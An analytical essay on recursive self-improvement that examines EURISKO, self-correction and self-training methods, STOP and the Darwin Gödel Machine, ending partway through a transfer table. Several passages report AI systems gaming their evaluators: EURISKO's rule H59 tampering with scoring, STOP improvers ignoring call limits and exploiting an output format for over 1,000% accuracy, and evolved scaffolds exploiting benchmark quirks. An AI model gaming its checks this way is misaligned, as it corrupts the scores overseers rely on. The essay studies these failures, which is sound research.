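In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) settled on a third explanation, that the programs knew too little. He argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, and that EURISKO knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old does. His new project, Cyc, was an attempt to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to learn mostly on its own, which he expected to happen around the end of 1994. Liu (2025) reports in *Cyc* that the project still showed no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years, 30 million rules and $200 million. That counts against Lenat's explanation, though the form in which Cyc held its knowledge could also have been the problem.

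### Five human roles

Lenat chose EURISKO's goal, wrote its evaluator, picked among its candidate rules, decided when to put a fleet into use, and set its computing budget. People still do these jobs for modern systems. A definition that rules out all "human guidance" treats all five as equally important.

Choosing the goal is probably the easiest human contribution to excuse, because a goal does not tell a system how to reach it. A Gödel machine gets its utility function from its designers, but it still has to find every rewrite itself. The case for counting the choice against a system is that deciding what to work on is a large part of research, and people still mostly do it. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, call choosing what deserves evaluation a separate problem from checking whether an answer is right. Human choice of goals might count against a system if people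 kept choosing new ones in response to each result, because they would then be directing the research as it went along.

The case against a human-written evaluator is stronger, because the evaluator defines what "better" means. Chen and colleagues make this part of their central distinction. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. By that standard, a system that kept getting better at improving itself would not be open-ended if people had written its test and the test never changed.

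Requiring a recursively self-improving system to be able to change its own evaluator seems too strict. H59 got its high worth because EURISKO's rules had access to the scoring system, and the scores became more trustworthy once Lenat had blocked access to some of the code. A fixed evaluator also lets people compare an early improver with a later one. If the standard changes along with the system, a higher score may only mean an easier test. But repairs that people make during a run should count as part of the human contribution. Lenat, for example, was helping to improve the system when he closed the loophole that H59 had found.

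When a person chooses which of a program's changes to keep, that selection can produce all of the improvement. Suppose a program makes ten random changes to itself each night. One raises its score by two points, and each of the other nine lowers it by one. If the program keeps all ten, it loses seven points a night. If a person keeps only the good one, the program gains two points a night indefinitely, even though its proposals never get better. Someone who saw only the scores would think the program was steadily improving itself.

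An automatic test could make the same choices and produce the same score, but a system that relies on a person to choose can do less without help. Human selection also does not rule out improver gain. If the program learned to propose five good changes a night instead of one, it would be a better improver no matter who selected the changes, and a swap test could show this if the same selection procedure applied to both versions. Human selection should therefore disqualify the claim that a program improves itself autonomously, but not the claim that a program and its users together are improving recursively, which is the kind of case that Sienicki and Sienicki want to include.

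Human approval before deployment can resemble human selection without necessarily adding anything to the system's quality. If engineers approve 19 of every 20 new versions and reject the other because of a legal problem, the system is doing nearly all the selecting. If they approve one in 20 because it is the only one that works, the engineers are selecting among candidates, even if the step is called approval. A person with a veto can also slow or stop the loop, which matters a great deal for safety and for forecasts of speed but has little bearing on whether the next version would be better at making improvements.

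The budget is the weakest reason to disqualify a system, since every physical process has limited resources. But steady gains may depend on a growing budget, which can mislead people about returns. A lab also does some selection when it ends disappointing runs early and extends promising ones. These are reasons to record the budget and the rule for spending it, but not to require that a system fund its own computing.

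### Degrees of loop closure

The survey names three degrees of human review: "human-in-the-loop", where a person checks each change; "human-on-the-loop", where people audit the results of an automatic signal; and "closed loop", where nobody does either. Nearly all of the surveyed work is human-on-the-loop.

EURISKO is hard to place in this scheme. It scored its own rules overnight, which is an automatic signal, but Lenat's morning reviews were more than an audit because they changed which rules survived. If EURISKO belongs in the middle group, it is grouped with AIDE², even though AIDE² meets the condition of autonomy from human selection and EURISKO does not. The survey's finding therefore shows that people still oversee almost all of this work, but not how often they are responsible for the gains.

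The finding also covers only published research. Chen and colleagues describe their collection as a sample and note that outsiders can see inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies release. Closed loops could be more common inside those companies than in the literature.

Closed loops are rare in that literature for every kind of improvement. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential combination to be a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with no human review. EURISKO came close to this during overnight runs, until Lenat protected part of its code.

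## Self-correction and self-training in language models

EURISKO kept its new rules from one night to the next, but in papers about language models, "self-improve" can also mean revising a single answer without keeping the revision for later use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change a model's state, such as its weights or memory, from methods that use more computation on a question and usually leave no lasting change. Self-Refine makes the shortest-lived changes, because it revises only one answer. Reflexion keeps notes between attempts at the same task, and several training methods change the model's weights permanently.

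### Revising an answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) used one frozen model in three roles, each with its own prompt. The model writes an answer, criticizes it, and rewrites it using the criticism. The last two steps repeat up to four times, and each rewrite prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms. In one example, the model wrote a loop to add up the whole numbers from 1 to *N*, criticized the loop as slow, and replaced it with the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

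Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own output, raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies 74.6% of the time and its original replies 25.4% of the time. But on grade-school math, GPT-4 only went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 did not improve at all. For 94% of the math problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gains tended to shrink with each rewrite. On a task that required a model to use a long list of given words, the average score went from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7. Self-Refine fails the persistence condition because the model does not carry any improvement over to the next task.

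In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the agent reads the note before trying again. The memory holds at most three notes, and the model's weights never change.

One Reflexion experiment used 134 text-based household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The agent wrote a note whenever it had repeated an action more than three times with the same result, or had taken more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of the tasks within 12 trials, while an agent that started over without notes stopped improving after about six. The notes last beyond a single attempt, but they only help with further attempts at the same task, so Reflexion as tested does not meet the persistence condition either. It would meet the condition if the agent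 carried its notes over to new tasks.

### Correction without an answer key

When Reflexion answered factual questions, its evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much access to the correct answer matters. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, up to twice. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched an answer key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

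| Model and test | First answer | After revision with the key | After two revisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key helps a lot because it stops the model from changing correct answers and lets it eliminate wrong ones. The common-sense test has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random option it hadn't tried yet, two rounds would have raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Guessing, without any reasoning about the mistakes, would therefore have produced most of the improvement in the table.

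Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the math problems. It changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same problems. Other wordings of the review prompt did not help. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

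Some earlier gains from self-correction also came from unfair comparisons. On Self-Refine's word-list task, the opening prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every word, but the feedback did. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the opening prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words on its first try, and revision reduced this to 75.1%. They also tested debates in which three copies of a model criticize each other's answers. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on math, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers.

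Later researchers have mostly accepted the finding but narrowed its scope. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that almost every new system from 2026 bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running code, and that papers on unaided correction have become rare. One analysis they cover suggests that unaided revision still helps somewhat when a model rechecks explicit requirements rather than open-ended reasoning. Another, which tested nine models on literary translation, found that revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less reliably.

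The 2023 scores are weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger. Developers now often train models on problems with checkable answers, which can reward a model for catching its own mistakes before it gives a final answer. This may improve unaided correction, but the improvement still depends on an outside signal, now supplied during training instead of during use.

### Training on self-generated data

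Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used an answer key to make lasting changes to a model. A model with six billion weights writes its reasoning and an answer for each of thousands of questions. STaR keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. For each question the model got wrong, it shows the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. The researchers then fine-tune a model, or train it further, on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and the resulting model writes the data for the next round.

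STaR reached 72.5% on the common-sense test. The same model scored 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning, and a model 30 times larger trained that way scored 73.0%. On addition problems, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds. Accuracy on grade-school math rose much more slowly, from 3.1% before training to 10.1% after 36 rounds without hints, and then to 10.7% after another ten rounds with hints. Without hints, the model trains only on questions it solves, so the process stops once it can't solve any new ones.

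In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own answers without using an answer key. (The lead author is a different Huang from the lead author of the 2023 paper.) A Google model with 540 billion weights answered each training question 32 times. The researchers treated the most common answer as correct and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that led to it. This worked because answers that many attempts agreed on were usually right. On new grade-school math problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. The model also improved on six benchmarks that had supplied no training questions, which is some evidence that the gains generalize.

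The experiment included only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the gains would have shrunk in later rounds, but the scores suggest that they would. Before training, a single answer scored 56.5% and a vote among 32 answers scored 74.4%, a gap of 17.9 points. After training, the scores were 73.5% and 82.1%, a gap of 8.6 points. If the training mainly teaches a model to give the answer it would have voted for, the model would have had about half as much to learn from a second round.

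Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, replaced the vote with the model's own scores. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one out of five. They trained it to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one. They did this twice but count three iterations because they include the initial fine-tuning.

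GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, preferred the model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before self-training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The second gain was almost as large as the first, but the second round used 6,942 pairs of responses instead of 3,964. The average response also more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and judges tend to favor longer responses. In a small blind test, the researchers themselves also judged that the responses had improved. Accuracy on grade-school math problems, however, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak at mathematics, where a model's ratings of its own answers are least reliable.

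*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write good training data. In an inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. In an outer loop, SEAL trains the original model to write self-edits like those that helped most.

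A model that studied its own self-edits answered 39.7% of the questions correctly before this training and 47.0% after two rounds. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. Studying self-edits from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. When the researchers had the model learn one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, so even a change to the weights may not last.

People wrote the instructions that told SEAL's model what kind of text to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a newer model write those instructions too, and choose some of the training settings. Its best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instructions. The model's proposals also quickly became very similar, which left it with few new ideas to test.

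### Why a lasting change is not enough

Recursion requires persistence, because a change that disappears can't affect the next one. But persistence isn't sufficient. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot every night on customers' corrections from that day, always using the same training program. The chatbot might improve for years, and every change would last, but the chatbot would do nothing to produce the next change. Gong and colleagues call this kind of process "persistent system adaptation" and reserve "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates.

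Self-training can look like the chatbot's case, because the training rule stays the same. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified version in which the model's reward for giving answer *y* to question *x* in round *t* is

*r*ₜ(*y* | *x*) = log *π*ₜ(*y* | *x*),

where *π*ₜ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the current model gives that answer. Every round uses the same formula for the reward and minimizes the same form of loss. The model changes, but it has no influence over either formula.

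The best counter-argument is that the model is part of the improver, so a better model may be a better improver even though the training rule is fixed. The reward in the formula depends on *π*ₜ, so when the model changes, the signal that guides its next change also changes. The rule also can't improve anything without data, and in these systems the model writes the data. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR in this way, with better reasoning producing better training data, which in turn produces better reasoning.

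There is some evidence that self-training can improve a model's grading. Yuan and colleagues found that their model's agreement with people about which of two responses was better rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the model received no new examples of grading after the start. This measures part of the improver directly, but it doesn't show how much the better grading contributed to the next round. A swap test would measure that contribution by having the early and late models grade responses for two copies of the same student, then comparing how much each copy improves.

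STaR comes close to such a test. In each round, Zelikman and colleagues trained the original model on the newest data instead of continuing to train the latest version, so the main difference between rounds was which version had generated the data. Data from later versions generally produced better models, until progress levelled off. However, the researchers usually increased the number of training steps by 20% per round, which makes it about five times as large by the tenth round, so some of the gain may have come from the longer training.

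A model that is better at its tasks can also be a worse source of training data. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR-style training as often making a model's calibration much worse, so that its confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. That would matter little for STaR, which checks answers against a key, but a lot for a system that has to judge its own answers. Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that their model needed more randomness in its answers after training, probably because the answers had become more alike, which makes a vote among them less informative. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which has a model write the problems as well as solve them, warns that a model without outside grounding can reinforce its own errors.

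The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in self-rewarding models, a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and encourages the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It describes a follow-up method called Meta-Rewarding, which tries to address this by having the model grade its own grading and training it on the results. This makes improving the evaluator a goal of the process instead of a side effect, although people still design the training rule.

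The counter-argument that the improver has changed seems right, at least for STaR, Self-Rewarding Language Models and SEAL. A fixed training rule shouldn't disqualify them, because almost any system has some part it never changes. But the rule limits how far the process can go. In STaR, making training data and solving the problems are practically the same skill, and once the model has solved every problem in the set, getting better at that skill produces no new solutions to learn from.

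Of the three, SEAL has the strongest claim to improver gain, because its outer loop rewards the model for how much its data helps a learner. In some experiments on visual puzzles, the model also chose the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so it controlled a small part of the training rule. But the rise from 39.7% to 47.0% does not isolate the effect of better self-edits, because the trained model was also the student that learned from them, and it might have become a better student. Zweiger and colleagues mention that a separate teacher could write the self-edits for a student. Having the trained and untrained versions write self-edits for the same student would show how much of the gain came from better self-edits.

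### A question for any self-improvement paper

For any of these papers, it is useful to ask whether a kept change alters how the next change is made. The changed part has to help produce the next change. Starting from different weights isn't enough, since that happens in all training. One way to check is to imagine using the old version of that part to produce the next change instead. If the next change would be the same, the kept change didn't alter how it was made.

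A yes establishes self-application, but not improver gain.

| Method | What it keeps | Does a kept change alter how the next change is made? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Nothing after the task | No |
| Reflexion | Up to three notes | Only within one task, where earlier notes inform later ones |
| Majority voting, as in Huang and colleagues, 2022 | New weights | Not tested, because there was no second round |
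| STaR | New weights, which write the next round's data | Yes, through the reasoning the model writes |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | New weights | Yes, through the responses and the scores |
| SEAL | New weights from the outer loop | Yes, through the self-edits, which the training directly targets |

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold around a frozen model counts as recursively self-improving only if the code it changes includes the code that makes the changes.

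## The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) is a program that uses a frozen language model to rewrite programs, including itself. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, call it the first use of language models for recursively self-improving code generation. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement, because Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022), in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, had already reported a model that could modify its own source code. STOP is the clearer test case because it modifies the same code that carries out the modifications.

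### How a round works

STOP begins with a seed improver, a Python function of about twenty lines that the researchers wrote. It takes a program, a utility function that scores programs, and access to a language model. The improver sends the model the program and a description of the utility function, usually its source code, with a prompt to improve the program. The model generates several candidates, and the improver scores each one and returns the best.

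Nothing in this procedure depends on what the program does, so the improver can take its own code as the input. It then needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use what they call meta-utility, an improver's average success at improving other programs:

*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)), summed over every task (*u*, *s*) in *D*

Here *I* is the improver and *L* is the language model, which never changes. *D* is a set of tasks and |*D*| is the number of tasks. Each task consists of a starting program *s* and a utility function *u*. The expression *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*) is the program the improver returns after working on *s*, and the outer *u* gives that program's score. An improver that turned three starting programs into programs scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would have a meta-utility of 0.7.

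In each round, the current improver works on its own code, with meta-utility as the score:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The seed improver, *I*₀, writes *I*₁, which writes *I*₂, and so on. The seed compares the new candidates only with each other, not with the version they would replace, so a round can make the improver worse. In one run, the tenth improver also kept the original program as a candidate, which reduces this risk.

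### Results with strong and weak models

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives 100 strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. The positions are secret and about 5% of the labels are wrong. The program has to label 20 new strings, and guessing would get half of them right.

The set *D* held five copies of this one task, because a language model's answers vary between attempts. STOP scored each rewrite of the improver by running it five times on a simple parity program and testing each resulting program. A round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4. When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, STOP showed it the general form of the meta-utility function but not the parity task, so it couldn't write a parity solver into the improver's code.

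With GPT-4, the average score over five runs on new instances of the puzzle started at 61% and rose in each of the first three rounds. GPT-3.5 started higher, at 65%, but its average fell, and only three of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. The average also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more gradually, partly because many of its changes, such as better documentation, were harmless.

GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed an improver that replaced bits of text at random, with a low probability for each line. This did little damage to a short parity program, so the improver could get a reasonable score. But when the improver was applied to its own code, which was longer, it broke that code. This failure is especially relevant to improver gain because it shows that an improver's success on other programs is an imperfect guide to its success on itself.

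Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and tested it on five tasks they had not used to select it.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
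| Dividing a network (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five tasks, but parity without noise is barely a new one, and the gain on the assignment problem was small.

### Better design or more attempts?

The seed improver samples one batch of candidates from the model. The improver in the transfer test samples three, each with a different randomness setting. This was within the budget, but some of the gain may come from having three times as many candidates to choose from.

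That effect has an upper limit. If one batch leads to an average score of *m*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of three equally good, independent batches will average at most 1 − (1 − *m*)³. For 3-SAT, *m* is 0.212 and the limit is about 51%, well below the improved version's 75.1%. So unless the seed was unlucky, something else about the new improver helped. On the other four tasks, the limit is higher than the improved score, so extra attempts could explain the whole gain.

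In one relevant comparison, Zelikman and colleagues tested a simple handwritten improver on the noisy parity task. It used its full budget, repeatedly picking the best candidate and trying to improve it. Without any self-improvement, it scored 64.2%, about three percentage points above the seed improver.

More recent experiments suggest that this problem is common. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models with a fixed budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Without test results to guide them, the models averaged 68.2% with their original scaffold and 67.4% after repeatedly rewriting it. Making five attempts with the original scaffold and letting the model choose one gave 72.3%. On the long games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, however, scaffold rewriting beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold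 by 80%.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the sources of such gains. They gave the original scaffold as much computation as the evolved one used, and disabled any tricks in the evolved scaffold that worked only because of how the benchmark was built. In the 21 cases with a clear gain, such tricks accounted for 54% of it on average and extra computation for 14%. That leaves at most about a third for improvements that might generalize, though that share was much higher on a benchmark of real software bugs. STOP hid its main task from GPT-4 during self-improvement, so it was probably less exposed to such tricks, but it was fully exposed to the effect of extra computation.

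### The strategies GPT-4 proposed

GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps a list of the best candidates so far and tries to improve each of them. It also proposed genetic algorithms, which combine pairs of candidates and make small changes to the results, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, but less often as the search goes on. Other versions improved a program one function at a time or shifted their attempts toward the settings that had worked best.

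These are all well-known methods, as Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 applied them to the problem of using a language model, and its training data ended in 2021, before researchers had published most similar scaffolds. The quality was uneven. Many of the genetic algorithms changed characters at random, which almost never produces working code, and only a few had the language model make the changes.

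Some proposals got around the rules. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, versions that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. Another proposal returned its parity predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. EURISKO's rule H59 had exploited its evaluator in a similar way 40 years earlier.

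### The frozen-model objection

Zelikman and colleagues write that because STOP doesn't alter the language model, "this is not full recursive self-improvement". They note that earlier theory assumed a system that could refine every part of its own code. The same objection applies to most later agents, including those that rewrite a whole codebase, like the one in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

The best argument for the objection is that the model proposes most of the improvements. The seed improver is little more than a prompt and a line of code that picks the highest score. The knowledge of beam search and the ability to write it in Python came from GPT-4's weights. With the same seed and procedure, GPT-3.5 mostly made the results worse, which suggests that the model's weights, which STOP doesn't change, determine whether the loop works at all.

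Ding and colleagues describe a contrasting case, in which the scaffold around a very small model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and succeeded on every task used in the search without ever calling the small model. But a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the scaffold, so the ideas still came from frozen weights.

A frozen model may also limit how far the process can go. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) assumes that any fixed weights *W* have a maximum quality, *V*\*(*W*), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. If so, the total gain from all future rounds cannot exceed *V*\*(*W*) minus the current quality, and the gain per round must eventually shrink toward zero. A system that started at 61% with a ceiling of 90% could gain at most 29 points, however many rounds it ran.

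The argument against the objection is that the scaffold is part of the improver. In the formula, the result *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*) depends on both *I* and *L*. When Zelikman and colleagues held GPT-4 fixed and changed only the code around it, the 3-SAT score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. *HELIX* (2026) generalizes this point by treating an agent's observed capability as a function of its model, scaffold, task, budget and verifier.

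In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), six frontier models each proposed and judged changes to their own scaffolds. All six improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 5.6 to 9.2 points. This is evidence against the idea that scaffolds matter only for weak models, by making up for things those models can't do by themselves. However, Wang and colleagues' results on the same benchmark are a reason not to credit all of the improvement to better design.

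Despite the ceiling they describe, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also think it's a mistake to look only at the weights. They suggest that a rewritten scaffold can widen the set of changes a frozen model can make. For example, an agent might write a script for testing parts of a program in isolation, then use it in later rounds to find fixes it previously couldn't check. They proposed an experiment to test this but did not run it.

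The objection seems right that the frozen model limits how far STOP can improve, but wrong that this limit keeps STOP from being recursive. Like Yudkowsky's compiler, a loop with a frozen model could be recursive and still stall. One fixed part doesn't disqualify STOP, just as a fixed training rule doesn't disqualify STaR. The frozen model is a good reason to doubt that STOP's returns would last, and it makes "a self-improving scaffold" a more accurate description than "a self-improving AI".

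### STOP against the six conditions

STOP clearly meets three of the conditions. It has persistence and self-application because it keeps each rewritten improver and uses it for the next round. It also has autonomy from human selection because, although people wrote the meta-utility score and chose the number of rounds, STOP uses that score to select which rewrite to keep.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) meets the generality criterion in a narrow sense. Its gains carried over to five tasks that had no role in selection, but all five were small algorithmic problems with automatic scores, and the test used only one improver. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand.

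Improver gain is harder to judge. In the transfer test, which resembles a swap test, the old and new improvers started from the same programs with the same maximum budget, and the new one did better. This is evidence that the new improver is better at improving small programs. Recursion requires it to be better at improving improvers, which meta-utility doesn't measure directly and the rising scores don't settle. A swap test in which *I*₀ and *I*₃ each rewrote the same improver would settle it, but Zelikman and colleagues don't report one.

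The STOP paper does describe a score that would come closer. It is based on flips of a weighted coin. On heads, the program being scored works on an ordinary task. On tails, it first produces a new version of itself, and another flip determines what that version does. If heads comes up with probability *λ*, the process uses an improver 1/*λ* times on average, so *λ* = 1/4 would mean an average of four uses. To score well, a program would have to be good at both ordinary tasks and producing new versions of itself. STOP's experiments did not use this score, which the 2023 version of the paper describes as more expensive to evaluate.

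### Why a few rounds say little about returns

Three rounds are too few to show whether STOP meets the sixth condition, sustained returns. Suppose a system gained 4 points, then 3, then 2, and each figure could be off by a point. Those results fit a steady gain of 3 points per round, which would total 30 points after ten rounds. They also fit gains that start at 4 and halve each round, which would never total more than 8.

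More rounds of the same experiment would not entirely solve the problem, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A system that starts at 61% can gain at most 39 points, so its gains must eventually shrink even if the improver keeps getting better. Later improvers can also use more of their budget than the seed did, so the experiment may not compare versions at equal effort. A useful test would need tasks with plenty of room for improvement and a fixed number of model calls for each version.

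The limited evidence suggests that returns were falling. Zelikman and colleagues write that the changes seemed to become less creative and smaller in scale over the rounds, with later ones mostly refining an existing idea, for example by storing results to avoid recalculating them. Some new ideas still appeared late. In the ten-round run, the improver first alternated between cautious and adventurous attempts at the seventh step, and at the eighth it started counting which kind worked better.

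## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley–Gödel Machine

STOP scores an improver by how well it improves other programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) instead tests coding agents on ordinary programming tasks, on the assumption that an agent that gets better at those will also get better at rewriting itself. The Huxley–Gödel Machine was a response to doubts about that assumption.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

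The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes this first agent as a frozen base model with a prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands. The other views and edits files, but it can only show or overwrite a whole file. The developers kept this agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The system picks agents at random, giving each one a weight of

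1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favors high scores, and the second favors agents that have had few chances so far. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

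In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, then decided what to change, although the paper's main text describes the parent as analyzing its own test logs. o1 received the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the parent's attempted fix, and the hidden tests used to grade that fix. It chose one general improvement and wrote it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carried out the request on its own code, producing a new agent. Since o1 had seen the hidden tests, answers could have leaked into the new agent's code. The developers read through logs and changes and found no sign of this.

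Testing takes a lot of compute, so the system does it in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, a new agent first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to another 140. The system discards any agent that can no longer edit code and keeps all the others, including those that score below their parents.

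### The 2025 runs

The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

A second run used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Claude still made the self-modifications, but OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. If the agents scored the same on the 50 in both evaluations, their score on the other 175 rose from about 14% to about 29%. It still doubled, but the gain was much smaller than on the exercises used in the search.

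The best SWE-bench agent could view part of a file and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest of the file. It summarized its history when the conversation grew too long for the model, and it tried again if a fix changed nothing except test files. After a later change, it produced up to three candidate fixes and chose among them.

All of these scores are now out of date. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from a scaffold that, with a small open model, solved 68.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset before any self-modification. Vals AI, which evaluates models, now lists SWE-bench as an archived benchmark. The 2025 runs are still useful for comparing designs.

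### Keeping the improver fixed

The developers ran several ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. In one, the starting agent made every modification, however good the agents in the archive became. ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, works this way. In another, the system had no archive and always modified the latest working version. In a third, the system kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

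| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

With a fixed improver, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points, and the Polyglot score by 14 of the 24. So an unchanging agent that kept proposing edits, with a benchmark to pick the good ones, would have produced more than half of the improvement without recursion.

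The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are evidence of improver gain. The Polyglot gain, at least, probably isn't luck, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The share of working agents is more direct evidence, because it measures how often the improver avoids breaking what it edits. The shares of 51.3% and 32.5% correspond to 41 and 26 working agents over 80 iterations.

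The ablation is weaker evidence than a swap test because it compares whole runs. The runs had equal numbers of iterations, but each of the two main ablation runs on SWE-bench cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full run, partly because better agents tend to cost more to run. None of the ablations gives the starting agent the three attempts per task that the final agent could make, so some of the difference may come from extra computation, as it may have in STOP.

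The fixed improver was also unusually bad, because it had to rewrite a whole file to change one line of an agent's code. An improver that could change was able to fix this, and that fix alone could account for much of its advantage. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the improver got better once or kept getting better. Comparisons with improvers frozen at iterations 20 and 40, or with a fixed improver that had a good editing tool, would have helped to settle this.

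Removing the archive hurt performance even more than holding the improver fixed. Without the archive, the Polyglot score didn't rise, and the share of working agents was no higher than with the fixed improver, even though these agents modified themselves. Self-application can make an agent worse as well as better, since a bad edit damages the agent that makes the next one. The archive lets the search go back to an earlier agent.

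### Transfer to other models and tasks

The developers also tested whether the improvements carried over to settings that had played no part in the search.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
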